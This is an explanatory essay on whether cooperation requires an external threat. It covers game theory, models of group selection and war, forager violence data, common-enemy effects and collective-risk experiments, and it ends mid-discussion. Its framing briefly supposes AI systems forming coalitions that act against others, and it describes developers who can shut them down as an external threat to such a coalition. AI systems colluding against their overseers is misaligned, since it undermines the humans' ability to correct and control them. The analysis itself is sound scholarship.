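# Whether cooperation needs an external threat, and what evolutionary accounts imply for coalitions of AI systems

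## What makes cooperation fragile, and what counts as a threat

Cooperation is behaviour by which one individual benefits others, usually by giving something up. Lions hunt together, worker ants forgo reproduction to help their colony, and neighbours mend each other's fences. Biologists, economists and political scientists have tried to explain cooperation because an individual who takes the benefit without giving anything up seems bound to come out ahead. Some explanations hold that members of a group help each other because a rival, a predator or some other danger threatens them all, and that they will stop once the danger has gone. Other researchers think that punishment of shirkers, long acquaintance or kinship can hold a group together without an outside danger.

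Developers now run AI systems in groups, and these systems could form a coalition, acting together against others or without them. If cooperation needs an opponent, the coalition might break up soon after beating its opponent. The companies and states that direct AI might likewise cooperate only as long as they see a common danger.

*The evolution of cooperation*, the John Templeton Foundation's review of the biological research, uses a thought experiment to show how cooperation can collapse. Some spiders share all the food they gather. A mutant is born that eats the shared food but gathers none. It spends less energy than the others and has more offspring, which inherit its habits, and after enough generations no spider gathers. Every spider was better off when they all gathered, but natural selection favours whatever leaves more offspring now, regardless of the later effects.

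Under the John Templeton Foundation review's biological definition, a behaviour counts as cooperation only if selection favoured it because it benefits the recipient, so a cow is not cooperating with a fly that lays eggs in its dung, even though the fly benefits. Nowak (2006), in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, describes cooperation as selfish replicators giving up some of their own reproduction to help one another. Game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on what others choose, use the word more broadly, for any arrangement in which everyone gains if each bears a cost. Defecting means withholding the costly act while benefiting from other people's.

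### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of the spiders' problem. Two players choose at the same time, without a binding agreement, whether to cooperate or defect. The table gives one player's payoffs, and the game is the same for the other player.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 5 | 1 |

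If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 5 and cooperating earns 3. If the other player defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns nothing. Defecting earns more either way, so two players who reason like this both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Game theorists call this a social dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting but all do worse if all defect than if all cooperate. Taking turns exploiting each other also earns less than cooperating, since 5 and 0 average 2.5.

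Mutual defection is also the game's only equilibrium, the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation tested a game of this kind in 1950 by having two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. The colleagues did not defect in every round. The mathematician John Nash, after whom the equilibrium is named, replied that this did not weaken the case for defecting in a game of one round.

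Cooperation can also fail for lack of trust. In the stag hunt, a game based on a story by Rousseau, two hunters can bring down a deer only together, while either can catch a hare alone. In *The Stag Hunt*, Skyrms (2001) sets the payoffs at 4 for a shared stag, 3 for a hare whatever the other does, and 0 for hunting stag alone. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, because a hunter whose partner hunts stag would get less by switching to hare. Mutual hare hunting is also an equilibrium, and a safer one. A hunter who thinks his partner will hunt stag with probability *p* expects 4*p* from the stag and 3 from the hare, so he should hunt stag only if *p* is above three quarters. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each player would defect even if he trusted the other completely.

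Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), who train AI agents on such games, distinguish "greed" from "fear" in *Fairness over Equality*. Greed is present when defecting against a cooperator gives a higher payoff than cooperating with one, and fear when defecting against a defector gives a higher payoff than cooperating with one. The prisoner's dilemma has both (5 is more than 3, and 1 is more than 0), the stag hunt has only fear, and a third game, chicken, has only greed.

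### Many players

Larger groups face the same problem in the public goods game, a common economics experiment. Each player starts with some money and may put it into a shared pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among all the players, including those who put in nothing.

Suppose five players in a public goods game have 10 each, and whatever they contribute is tripled and split equally among all five. If everyone contributes, the pot grows to 150 and each receives 30. If nobody does, each keeps 10. If four contribute, each of them receives 24, while the player who held back has 34. If only one contributes, he ends up with 6 and the others with 16. Whatever the others do, a player who contributes ends up with 4 less than if he had kept his money, because the 10 he puts in returns only 6 to him. The dilemma exists whenever the multiplier is above 1, so that the group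 gains, and below the number of players, so that the giver loses. *SocialJax* (2025), a set of test environments for AI agents, applies the concepts of fear and greed to such groups. Fear means that defectors earn more than cooperators when few others cooperate, and greed means that they earn more when many do. Both are present in the public goods game.

In this game, a larger group weakens the incentive to contribute. With ten players and the same multiplier, a contributor gets back only 3 of the 10 he puts in. Geoffrey Brennan and Michael Brooks, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, think real public goods are different. If each addition to the good is worth less than the one before, the temptation to hold back grows with the number of people already contributing, and group size matters little.

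Some joint tasks have a threshold, and this changes the game more than one might expect. Thirteen votes out of twenty-five carry an election. A supporter who knows that exactly twelve others will vote gains by voting, since the result hangs on him, and a turnout of exactly thirteen supporters is therefore an equilibrium. But he has to know it. With little idea of what the rest will do, he reasons that his vote will probably be futile or superfluous, and he stays at home. (The collective-risk dilemma, which researchers use to study shared danger, also has a threshold.)

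### Selection by imitation

Evolutionary game theory studies which behaviours spread, without the assumption used so far that players calculate. Its main tool is the evolutionarily stable strategy, which the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price popularised in 1973. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once it is common, no rare alternative can displace it by selection. The test is whether the common strategy earns more against itself than a newcomer earns against it. If the two earn the same, the common strategy must earn more against the newcomer than the newcomer earns against another newcomer.

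That test is stricter than equilibrium. Suppose two players each choose between two options, and each earns 2 if both pick the first option and 1 otherwise. A population in which everyone picks the second option is in equilibrium, because nobody gains by changing alone. But nobody loses by changing either, so a few players may drift to the first option. When two of them meet, they each earn 2, and the first option starts to spread.

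In the prisoner's dilemma, defection is stable against a lone cooperator, who earns 0 while the defectors earn 1 from each other. Cooperation is not stable, because a lone defector among cooperators earns 5 while they earn 3. In the stag hunt, hunting stag and hunting hare are both stable.

None of this requires genes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) describes a simple learning rule in which each player compares last round's earnings with those of a randomly chosen player and, if the other earned more, copies that player's strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. The economist Karl Schlag proved in 1998 that a population following this rule changes according to the replicator dynamics, equations that biologists use for natural selection. So "evolution" may mean people changing their habits or, in principle, programs copying more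 successful programs.

Cooperation can collapse quickly in the prisoner's dilemma. Let *p* be the share of cooperators in a large population whose members meet at random. A cooperator earns 3*p* on average and a defector earns 5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 4*p*. The defector always earns 1 + *p* more, so no defector gains by switching to cooperation. If each strategy's share of the next generation matches its share of total earnings, a population that starts with 90% cooperators has 84% after one generation, 48% after four and 5% after seven. Average earnings fall from 2.9 to 1.2 over those seven generations.

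In a stag hunt, whether cooperation spreads depends on how many hunters cooperate at the start. Hunting stag earns 4*p*, where *p* is the share of hunters who hunt stag, and hunting hare earns 3. If hunters imitate whoever earns more, stag hunting spreads when its initial share is above three quarters and dies out when it is below.

### Four things called "threat"

People who say that cooperation rests on threat may mean any of four things. A rival group may attack or crowd out one's own. A natural hazard, such as a flood or a predator, may strike everybody. The group may punish members who defect. Or a partner may stop helping someone who has let him down. Only the first two are external threats, meaning dangers to the whole group from outside it. Punishment by fellow members is an internal sanction. Losing a partner's future help is also internal, and it works even if nobody sets out to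 punish anyone. Skyrms finds this mechanism in Hobbes, who warned that a man who breaks his covenants cannot expect others to take him into their society, and in Hume, who does a service because he foresees one in return. With enough repetition, the prospect of losing future help turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

Lumping the four together would make the claim that cooperation needs a threat nearly impossible to refute, since almost any reason not to defect could count as a threat. The claim worth arguing about is that cooperation needs an external threat.

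An external threat does not automatically help, either. Whether it does depends on whether the members' choices affect the harm. If a flood takes 4 from each player regardless of what they do, the earlier payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 all drop by 4, and defection is still the better choice against either move. Demir and colleagues give a similar example, in which a prisoner with an earlier conviction serves five extra years under every outcome and faces the same dilemma as before. Now suppose the flood takes 4 from each player unless both cooperate, say by building a dam together. Mutual cooperation still pays 3, but defecting against a cooperator now pays 1, mutual defection pays −3, and cooperating alone pays −4. Greed is no longer a reason to defect, but fear still is, which makes this a stag hunt. It is a fairly easy one, because cooperating is worthwhile for anyone who puts the chance of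 the other's cooperation above one third.

A raiding party that takes 4 unless both defend the village would produce the same numbers. But unlike floods, rivals react to what the group does and may gain from its losses, and the group can sometimes buy them off or defeat them for good. Whether a threat is external also depends on where one draws the group's boundary. A developer who can shut down AI systems is an external threat to a coalition of those systems alone, but an internal source of sanctions if the developer and the systems count as one team.

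### Danger without fear

Demir and colleagues use "fear" to mean that being exploited yields a lower payoff than mutual defection. Their agents are programs that learn by reinforcement, adjusting their behaviour to collect more of a numerical reward. If an agent defects because of that difference in payoffs, no reference to feeling is needed to explain it. The John Templeton Foundation review draws a related distinction between apparent and actual purpose. A bacterium scavenges iron as though it wanted iron, while a person may pick up a piece of iron because she does want it.

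In people, the feeling of fear often accompanies danger, in the sense of a change in payoffs, but either can occur without the other. A rumour of war may frighten a town that nobody means to attack, and selection can favour groups that happen to be prepared for a hazard nobody has noticed. An AI system may face danger in the payoff sense without feeling fear. Evidence that frightened people cooperate therefore applies to AI systems only to the extent that the change in payoffs, rather than the fear, caused the cooperation. Language-model agents, AI systems that choose actions using a model trained largely on human writing, are a harder case, because a described danger might shift their choices as it shifts what people write, even if the payoffs stay the same.

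### Starting and lasting

A threat could help cooperation start or help keep it going. In Skyrms's game, imitation alone will never turn a population of hare hunters into stag hunters, because hunting hare has the highest payoff when nearly everyone does it. A danger that pushed more than three quarters of them into hunting stag together would make the switch possible, and stag hunting would then continue even if the danger disappeared. In the dam example, the underlying game is a prisoner's dilemma, so once the flood risk ends, the payoffs return to 5, 3, 1 and 0 and cooperation decays as in the calculation above. Whether cooperation needs a lasting threat therefore depends a good deal on the game the group faces once the threat is gone.

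Even stable cooperation in a stag hunt may not last. If players occasionally switch strategies at random, Skyrms reports, the population spends almost all its time hunting hare in the long run. He and Robin Pemantle also built a model in which cooperation can start without any danger. Agents in the model learn whom to meet as well as what to do. When they change partners much faster than they change strategies, stag hunters find each other and prosper, and the hare hunters slowly come to imitate them.

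If a disposition to cooperate evolved because of ancient wars, it could still operate in people who have never seen a war, so its violent origin would not prove that cooperation needs violence today.

There are four main views on whether cooperation needs an external threat. The first is that cooperation within groups evolved through conflict between groups and weakens when there is no rival. A broader version holds that any shared danger, human or natural, can sustain cooperation if members can avert it only by helping one another. The third view is that a group can sustain cooperation by punishing defectors, even without an outside threat. The fourth is that even punishment is unnecessary, because helping has a net evolutionary benefit when the same partners keep meeting or when the help goes to relatives.

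## The view that cooperation depends on rival groups

The idea that outside enemies hold a group together is older than evolutionary biology. The North African historian Ibn Khaldun argued in the *Muqaddimah* (1377) that hardship and danger give desert tribes *asabiyya*, a solidarity that lets them conquer richer and more settled peoples. Once they rule, they live in comfort behind city walls and pay others to defend them. Their solidarity then decays, usually within three or four generations, and another tribe overthrows them.

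In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin reasoned that tribes whose members were brave, loyal and ready to defend each other would defeat other tribes, and that their moral qualities would spread as a result. The American biologist Richard Alexander thought that rival groups explained why people live in large groups. In *The Biology of Moral Systems* (1987), he argued that once humans had largely mastered predators and other natural dangers, their main danger was other humans, and only a large, united group could withstand them.

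### Selection within groups and between them

Darwin also saw that bravery should become rarer within the tribe even while it helps the tribe win, because the bravest men die in battle more often than others and leave fewer children. The same problem applies to any altruistic act, which in biology means one that lowers the actor's expected number of offspring and raises the group's average.

To weigh the two effects against each other, the economist Samuel Bowles (2006), in *Group Competition, Reproductive Leveling, and the Evolution of Human Altruism*, uses an equation that the geneticist George Price published in 1970. If the total population stays the same size, the share of altruists changes over one generation by

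(variation between groups) × *B* − (variation within groups) × *C*

Here *B* is how steeply a group's average number of offspring rises with its share of altruists, and *C* is the number of offspring that an individual loses by being an altruist. Let *F* be the fraction of all the variation that lies between groups. Altruism spreads if the first term is larger than the second, that is, if *F* × *B* is greater than (1 − *F*) × *C*. Rearranged, the condition is

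*B* / *C* > (1 − *F*) / *F*

Suppose *F* is 0.08. Then 0.92 divided by 0.08 is 11.5, so the group has to gain more than 11.5 for every 1 that the altruist gives up. An *F* of 0.08 already means that groups differ a good deal. With two groups of equal size and altruists making up half the total population, it would mean about 64% altruists in one group and 36% in the other. (*B* is a net figure, after subtracting what the altruists themselves lose. Without that subtraction, the ratio has to exceed 1 / *F*, or 12.5.)

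A group of altruists could meet this condition without a rival, by raising more children and sending some of them to settle elsewhere. But if other groups already occupy all the good land, the extra children have nowhere to go and compete with each other, which cancels the advantage. Bowles assumes that the land is full, so altruists can spread only by helping their group take over another group's territory. Even then the other group need not be an enemy, because Bowles counts natural disasters among the "contests" that a group may fail to survive, leaving its land to groups that survive.

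### How altruism and hostility could evolve together

Hostility to outsiders also needs explaining, because it means forgoing trade and risking death. In *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, Choi and Bowles (2007) therefore tried to explain war and altruism together. They simulated 20 groups of 26 members each over successive generations. Every member is either altruistic or not, and either parochial (hostile to other groups) or tolerant. Only parochial altruists fight, because tolerant members have no quarrel with outsiders and non-altruists will not risk their lives for others.

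1. The groups meet in pairs. The chance of a hostile meeting is one minus the product of the two groups' shares of tolerant members. If half of each group is tolerant, that is 75%.
2. In a peaceful meeting, each tolerant member gains a little from every tolerant member of the other group, as in trade. Parochial members gain nothing.
3. A hostile meeting turns into war with a probability equal to the difference between the groups' shares of parochial altruists. If one group has 70% and the other 40%, the chance of war is 30%. The stronger group then wins with a probability of 65%, and otherwise the war is a draw.
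4. Each fighter on either side dies with a probability of 14%. If one side loses, its surviving members die with a probability of 2.5 times the difference in strength (75% in this example), and children of the winners take their places.
5. The members of each group play a public goods game in which an altruist pays 0.01 to produce 0.02, shared equally by the whole group.
6. Members have children in proportion to their earnings. Each child takes each trait from one parent or the other at random, with occasional mutations, and a quarter of the new generation moves to another group.

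In *Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, Choi and Bowles (2007) start with only tolerant non-altruists and repeat these steps for 50,000 generations. The population spends most of its time in one of two states. In the peaceful state, about 15% of people are altruists, about 15% are parochial, and 24% of meetings between groups are hostile. In the warlike state, both shares are about 85% and three quarters of meetings are hostile. The population seldom moves between these states, but a move can take fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years.

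Neither altruism nor parochialism does well alone. A tolerant altruist makes sacrifices for the public good, but without wars these gain her group no land. A parochial non-altruist gives up trade with other groups and provokes conflicts in which he will not fight. When the two traits occur together, hostility to outsiders leads to wars, and altruists' willingness to fight helps their group win. A parochial altruist would still have more children if he switched to another type, even after accounting for the greater risk that his group would lose. Parochial altruists spread because evenly matched groups avoid war, so the groups they defeat and replace tend to have few parochial altruists.

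In the simulation's warlike state, 3.6% of people die in war each generation. This is not implausibly high, since it is less than a third of the share that Choi and Bowles cite from archaeology and ethnography. They admit that nobody has shown that the genes in their model exist. The simulated people also cannot punish anyone or remember how a partner behaved, so the results show that rivalry can sustain altruism, but not whether something else could too. *The demography of human warfare can drive sex differences in altruism* calls the evidence mixed on whether altruism and hostility go together in real people. Experiments with people who have lived through wars are a more direct test.

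### Were ancient wars deadly enough?

Bowles (2009), in *Did Warfare Among Ancestral Hunter-Gatherers Affect the Evolution of Human Social Behaviors?*, estimated how costly an altruistic act could be and still spread through war. The greatest cost, in offspring, is

2 × *k* × *a* × (*F* / (1 − *F*) + 1 / *n*)

where *k* is the chance that a group faces a fight to the finish in a given generation, *a* is how steeply its chance of winning rises with its share of altruists, and *n* is the size of the group. The 2 is there because a winning group doubles in size and a losing group disappears. The term 1 / *n* allows for the altruist's own small share in the improved chance of victory. Apart from that term, this is the *F* condition again, with 2 × *k* × *a* as the benefit to the group.

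Bowles estimated *k* from 15 sets of archaeological remains and 8 ethnographic records of hunter-gatherers. War caused 14% of deaths on average, with a range from zero at Gobero in Niger to 46% at a burial site in Nubia. An average group loses half its wars, so *k* is twice the share of deaths due to war, or 0.28. He found 18 genetic estimates of *F*, with a median of 0.075.

Bowles's best data came from Arnhem Land in northern Australia, where he had both death rates and genetic data for neighbouring peoples. *F* was only 0.04 there. Among the Murngin, war caused 21% of deaths, and altruism that reduced a person's offspring by up to 13% could have spread. For the Tiwi, with 10% of deaths due to war, the limit was 6.4%, and for the more peaceful Anbara, with 4.5%, it was 2.9%. A 3% reduction is substantial, because without competition between groups it would cut the share of altruists from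 90% to 10% in 150 generations. Bowles estimated that being a warrior reduced a person's offspring by a fifth of the share of deaths due to war, assuming that a fifth of warriors die in a war their group wins. For the Anbara that comes to 0.9%, well below their limit, so on his figures even the Anbara fought enough for a willingness to fight to spread.

Much depends on *a*, which nobody can measure for ancient hunter-gatherers. Bowles set it at 2 in these calculations but had used 1 and ½ in 2006. The largest sacrifice altruists can make falls in proportion, so with a value of ½ the limit for the Anbara drops to 0.7%. Altruism could spread at the lower values in the 2006 paper partly because Bowles also allowed for food sharing and monogamy, which protect altruists by narrowing the differences in how many offspring group members have. He thought the survival of the more altruistic groups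 was unlikely to have been enough without such customs, which would mean that rivalry between groups was not sufficient by itself.

At 25 years to a generation, the 150 generations come to nearly 4,000 years, so a disposition that evolved through war could persist through millennia of peace. The decay that Ibn Khaldun described takes three or four generations, far too few for genes to change much. If he was right about the dynasties, they decayed because habits or incentives changed.

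### Group competition and repeated dealings together

Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024), in *Super-additive cooperation*, doubt that either competition between groups or repeated interaction is enough for cooperation. They simulated 40 groups of 24 people playing a game in pairs. Both players start with the same sum. The first can give any part of it to the second, and the gift doubles in value. The second can then give back any part of her own money, which also doubles. If both give everything, both end up with twice what they started with, but in a single round each does better by giving nothing.

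A player's strategy is an opening gift and a rule for responding to the partner's last gift. An escalating player gives more than she received whenever she can, and two such players soon give everything. A de-escalating player gives less than she received, and two such players end up giving nothing. An ambiguous player answers small gifts with larger ones and large gifts with smaller ones.

Efferson and colleagues first have players interact for 100 rounds with the same partner from their own group, without competition between groups. Escalating players take over at first. But once everybody gives generously from the start, it hardly matters how strongly a player would escalate, so this part of the strategy drifts at random. Ambiguous players can invade some of the resulting populations. De-escalating players then displace the ambiguous players, and cooperation collapses. Cooperation survives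 if the programmer rules out ambiguous strategies, but Efferson and colleagues see no biological reason to do that.

They then tried competition between groups, with only one round per pair. Cooperation evolved only when three conditions were all met. Migration had to be fairly low, though in these simulations that still meant a third of each group moved every generation. The outcome of a competition had to depend very strongly on which group was richer. And people had to migrate before playing the game, because otherwise they took the gains from cooperation to other groups before the groups competed.

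When Efferson and colleagues combined repeated rounds with group competition, cooperation often evolved where neither had produced it alone. This happened even when migration was high and only 4% to 7% of the variation was between groups. Repeated rounds make generosity between escalating players possible, though fragile, and competition then favours the groups where that generosity has survived. The simulated players evolved to escalate with members of their own group and de-escalate with outsiders.

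The researchers looked for the same pattern among the Ngenika and the Perepka, two farming peoples in the Western Highlands of Papua New Guinea. Each player received five kina, about half of a high daily wage for a labourer, and knew only which group the partner came from. Before learning what the first player had given, the second player stated how much she would return for each possible gift. First players gave more to partners from their own group. Second players escalated with their own group and de-escalated with the other, as in the combined simulation. (Other researchers have since adapted the design for language-model agents.)

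The match is striking, but a study with about seventy players in each role, from two peoples, cannot show which history produced the behaviour. Parents might have taught it. The study is more informative about threat, because the two peoples lived some 30 km apart and nobody remembered any hostilities between them. People were generous to their own group when the other group posed no danger, and they gave something to outsiders too. If conflict shaped this behaviour, it did so long ago or in dealings with other neighbours.

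### Frontiers and empires

Peter Turchin, an ecologist who turned to studying history with mathematical models, revived Ibn Khaldun's theory in *Historical Dynamics* (2003) and *War and Peace and War* (2006). He argues that large empires tend to begin on frontiers between peoples with very different ways of life, such as farmers and steppe nomads. Generations of raiding and war force people on the frontier to cooperate on a larger scale. Rome developed on a frontier with the Gauls, and Muscovy on one with the Tatars. As an empire expands, the frontier moves away from its centre, where solidarity then declines.

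Turchin tested part of this with Thomas Currie, Edward Turner and Sergey Gavrilets in *War, Space, and the Evolution of Old World Complex Societies* (2013). They simulated the spread of horse-based warfare from the steppe across a map of Africa and Eurasia between 1500 BCE and 1500 CE. In the simulation, societies adopt institutions that hold large populations together but are hard to maintain, and societies that fail to keep them tend to lose wars. The results accounted for about two thirds of the variation in where large states actually arose.

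This is good evidence that war contributed greatly to the growth of states, but a large state may rest on coercion as much as on cooperation. Frontiers also brought new weapons, trade and plunder, any of which might help a ruler build an army. Turchin attributes the decline of empires in large part to growing inequality and rivalry within the elite, as well as to safety from outside threats.

### Killings among nomadic foragers

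If rivalry between groups shaped human nature before there were states, hunter-gatherer groups must have fought each other. In *Lethal Aggression in Mobile Forager Bands*, Fry and Söderberg (2013) examined every killing recorded in the earliest good ethnographic accounts of 21 nomadic societies. They counted 148 lethal events, 69 of them among the Tiwi. Where the accounts were clear about who was involved, 55% of the events had one killer and one victim. Men killed rivals over women, relatives avenged earlier killings, and people quarrelled over insults or stolen honey. About a third of all events arose from disputes between groups, but only about 15% did when the Tiwi were excluded. Ten of the societies had no killings by two or more people together, and three had no killings at all.

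Fry and Söderberg had expected this. Nomadic bands are small, have no leaders who could order anyone to fight, and own little worth stealing. People have relatives in neighbouring bands, and a band that falls out with another can move away.

Bowles (2013), in *Comment on Fry and Soderberg*, replied that they had measured the share of killings caused by conflict between groups, whereas his model depends on its share of all deaths. If a fifth of deaths are killings and other groups commit a quarter of those, war causes 5% of deaths, slightly more than among the Anbara. The Tiwi are the violent exception in Fry and Söderberg's sample, but their share of deaths from war is below the average in Bowles's, so leaving them out would raise his estimate. He also argued that motives are irrelevant to selection, since a raid to avenge a brother changes the population as much as a raid for land.

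He also objected to the sample. It excludes settled foragers, who lived on the richest coasts and rivers and often fought, and it leaves out archaeological evidence. All the societies in it lived under states that tried to suppress fighting. They also lived in a period of stable climate, whereas the sharp climate swings of the last ice age must have driven groups onto each other's land.

Bowles's data also have weaknesses. In his 2009 paper he conceded that archaeologists may prefer to publish evidence of violence, and that researchers often cannot tell from a wounded skeleton whether the killer came from another group. Gat (2015), in *Proving Communal Warfare Among Hunter-Gatherers*, argues that foragers did wage war as communities, while others still regard war as a late invention. According to Glowacki, in *Myths About the Evolution of War*, the argument is so heated partly because many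 people assume that the answer has implications for human nature today. Fry and Söderberg's results weaken the idea that every band lived under constant threat, but Bowles's argument requires only that some groups fought some of the time.

### Migration and the dispute over group selection

A more basic objection is that migration between groups lowers *F* by making the groups more alike. In the geneticist Sewall Wright's standard approximation, *F* settles at 1 / (1 + 4*M*), where *M* is the number of migrants who join a group each generation and have children there. Three migrants give an *F* of about 0.08, and twelve give 0.02, which was Wright's guess for human groups. The required ratio of benefit to cost rises steeply as *F* falls. The estimates of *F* here come from Bowles's 2006 paper, and the ratios follow from the condition above.

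| Population | *F* | Group benefit needed per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|
| !Kung bands, southern Africa | 0.007 | 142 |
| Wright's guess | 0.02 | 49 |
| Aboriginal Australian groups | 0.042 | 23 |
| Median of Bowles's estimates | 0.076 | 12 |
| Native Siberian populations | 0.170 | 4.9 |

Many biologists, following George Williams's *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966), concluded that differences between groups are too small for group selection to matter much. Bowles replies that most measured differences are well above Wright's guess, especially between peoples who speak different languages, and that groups often split along family lines, which makes the new groups less alike. But his argument works only if wars were mainly between distant peoples. If most fights were between neighbouring bands like those of the !Kung, altruism would have had little chance of spreading in this way.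 Efferson and colleagues similarly argue that the number of war deaths does little to settle the question unless one also knows which groups fought and who died.

Part of the dispute is about words. Bowles shows that a version of his condition is the same as Hamilton's rule, the standard condition for help between relatives to evolve, with *F* in place of relatedness. A biologist who dislikes the term "group selection" can therefore accept the calculation and call it kin selection. Under either name, researchers would still need to find out how much groups differed and how often one replaced another.

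Migration mixes genes between groups, but newcomers may adopt local customs, so groups can stay culturally different even when many people move. In *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, Handley and Mathew (2020) surveyed 759 people from nine clans of four herding peoples in Kenya. People were more willing to cooperate with members of other groups whose customs resembled their own. Handley and Mathew expected this pattern if competition between cultural groups had shaped norms of cooperation, but it could also arise without such competition if people trust those whose behaviour they can predict.

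Cultural competition does not have to be violent. The competitions in Efferson and colleagues' simulations can represent a war or one group's customs displacing another's. When neighbours copy a group's successful institutions, that group is winning such a competition without putting anyone in danger.

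## The view that any shared danger makes cooperation pay

A present danger may be enough to produce cooperation, without ancient wars or a rival group, if it makes helping worthwhile. The common-enemy effect is a rise in cooperation among agents who face the same external threat, which can be a storm as well as an army. *Common-Enemy Effects* (De Jaegher, 2021) reviews several explanations from game theory. Some treat the effect as a coalition against another contestant, or start from the idea that the enemy of my enemy is my friend. The simplest explanation, which requires only self-interest and a change in payoffs, is that danger makes each player's effort more critical to the outcome.

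Michael Mesterton-Gibbons and Lee Dugatkin made this argument about animals in 1992. As conditions in a prisoner's dilemma get harsher, cooperating becomes worthwhile for a player whose partner also cooperates, and the game turns into a stag hunt. If conditions get harsher still, cooperating becomes worthwhile even if the partner does not cooperate. Biologists call this by-product mutualism, because each animal looks after itself and helps the other only as a side effect. Under the strict biological definition given earlier, such behaviour is not cooperation, since selection would favour it even if it did not help the partner.

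### Accidents and enemies

De Jaegher and Hoyer (2012), in *Cooperation and the common enemy effect*, argue that the effect of a shared danger depends on whether it strikes at random or is aimed. In their model, several defenders share something valuable, such as a road network, and each can spend resources to protect one point in it. An attack then hits a single point, and everybody loses the shared resource unless that point is protected.

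Suppose three defenders can each protect one of three points, and doing so lowers a defender's payoff by 1. The resource is worth 1.8 to each of them. An accident is equally likely to hit any point, so protecting one saves the resource a third of the time. That is worth 0.6 to each defender, and the total benefit depends on the sum of their efforts. An enemy who can see the defences will always attack an unprotected point, so the benefit depends on the smallest effort. Each defender receives 1.8 if all three points are protected and nothing otherwise. The table shows one defender's payoff.

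| Partners who pay | Accident: pay | Accident: don't pay | Enemy: pay | Enemy: don't pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both** | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| **One** | 0.2 | 0.6 | −1 | 0 |
| **Neither** | −0.4 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

Against accidents, a defender always earns 0.4 more by not paying. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so all three defenders end up with 0 when each could have had 0.8. This happens whenever the resource is worth more to each defender than the cost of protection, but less than that cost times the number of defenders. Larger groups are therefore more likely to fail.

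Against an enemy that attacks the weakest point, a defender whose partners both contribute earns 0.8 by contributing and nothing by not contributing. Everyone contributing is now an equilibrium, but so is nobody contributing, which makes the game a stag hunt. The enemy would do better to attack at random, because attacking the weakest point punishes anyone who doesn't contribute. De Jaegher and Hoyer apply this to firms that secretly fix prices. If a competition authority investigates whichever firm is careless about secrecy, every firm has a reason to be careful. Random audits would tempt each firm to leave the precautions to the others.

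Cooperating in the stag hunt still requires a good deal of trust. A defender should contribute only if the chance that both partners will contribute is above 1 / 1.8, or 56%. If the partners decide independently, each has to be about 75% likely to contribute. With nine partners, each would have to be 94% likely to contribute.

Natural hazards and enemies differ less sharply than they do in the model. A flooding river presses on the whole length of a dike, so a gap anywhere lets the water in, and the dam described earlier produced a stag hunt without any enemy. The key factor is whether one person's shirking can undo everyone else's work, which is likely with an intelligent enemy but also with some natural hazards.

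Defenders may also be unsure which danger they face. In the example, if both partners contribute, a defender who contributes earns 0.8 in either case, while one who doesn't earns 1.2 against an accident and nothing against an enemy. So all three can keep cooperating as long as they think the chance of an enemy is above one third, even if the danger turns out to be an accident. De Jaegher and Hoyer conclude that a government that cares only about its citizens' welfare may still want to keep them uncertain about a foreign enemy. Announcing an enemy would not do much, since the government would have a reason to announce one whether or not it existed.

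De Jaegher and Hoyer do not think payoffs explain everything. They cite a 1994 experiment in which Gary Bornstein and a colleague found that people were twice as likely to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma with competition between groups as in an equivalent one without it.

### When more danger means less cooperation

If defending in the example means giving up 0.5 instead of 1, the comparison between accidents and enemies reverses. Against accidents, a defender gives up 0.5 to gain 0.6 whatever the others do, so everyone defends. Against an enemy, defending alone is still a waste because the enemy will attack somewhere else, and the group may get stuck with nobody defending. De Jaegher and Hoyer give the example of a row of houses close enough for fire to spread. A homeowner may install a cheap alarm against accidental fires even if no neighbour has one, but she has no reason to do so on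 her own against an arsonist who picks houses without alarms.

De Jaegher (2017), in *By-product mutualism with evolving common enemies*, finds that harsher conditions can similarly discourage cooperation when protection takes little effort and each defender's contribution is worth little without the other's. Suppose two defenders each have one point to protect. If there is a single accident, a lone defender has an even chance of saving the resource, which may justify a small effort. If accidents hit both points, a lone defender cannot save anything, so each wants to defend only if the other will. But if protection already took too much effort to be worthwhile for a lone defender, the same increase in danger encourages cooperation, because it turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

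An enemy can also lead people to defend themselves when they would all be better off if none of them did. Burglaries in a street may be too rare to justify the cost of alarms. But once most houses have alarms, a burglar will choose a house without one, so every owner has to buy one. De Jaegher and Hoyer think that countries with a common enemy may overspend on defence for the same reason, if an attack on one would do little damage to the others.

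### The collective-risk dilemma

*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) reports an experiment in which groups of six people shared a risk of losing money. Each player received €40 and, in each of ten rounds, gave €0, €2 or €4 to a common pool. If the pool reached €120, the players kept their remaining money, and the experimenters spent the pool on a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If it fell short, the players lost all their remaining money with a probability of 10%, 50% or 90%, depending on the group.

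To see when reaching the target is an equilibrium, suppose everyone plans to give 20. A player who goes along with this keeps 20. If he gives nothing instead, the group misses the target, and he keeps 40 with a probability of 1 − *p*, where *p* is the risk. Giving 20 is at least as good if

20 ≥ 40 × (1 − *p*), or *p* ≥ ½

Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, prove that unequal contributions do not get around this limit. No player will give more than 40*p*, so six players will give at most 240*p*, which reaches the target of 120 only if the risk *p* is at least one half. Everyone giving nothing is an equilibrium at any risk below 100%, because no player can reach the target alone.

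| Risk | Each player expects if all give 20 | Each player expects if nobody gives | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 36 | 0 of 10 |
| 50% | 20 | 20 | 1 of 10 |
| 90% | 20 | 4 | 5 of 10 |

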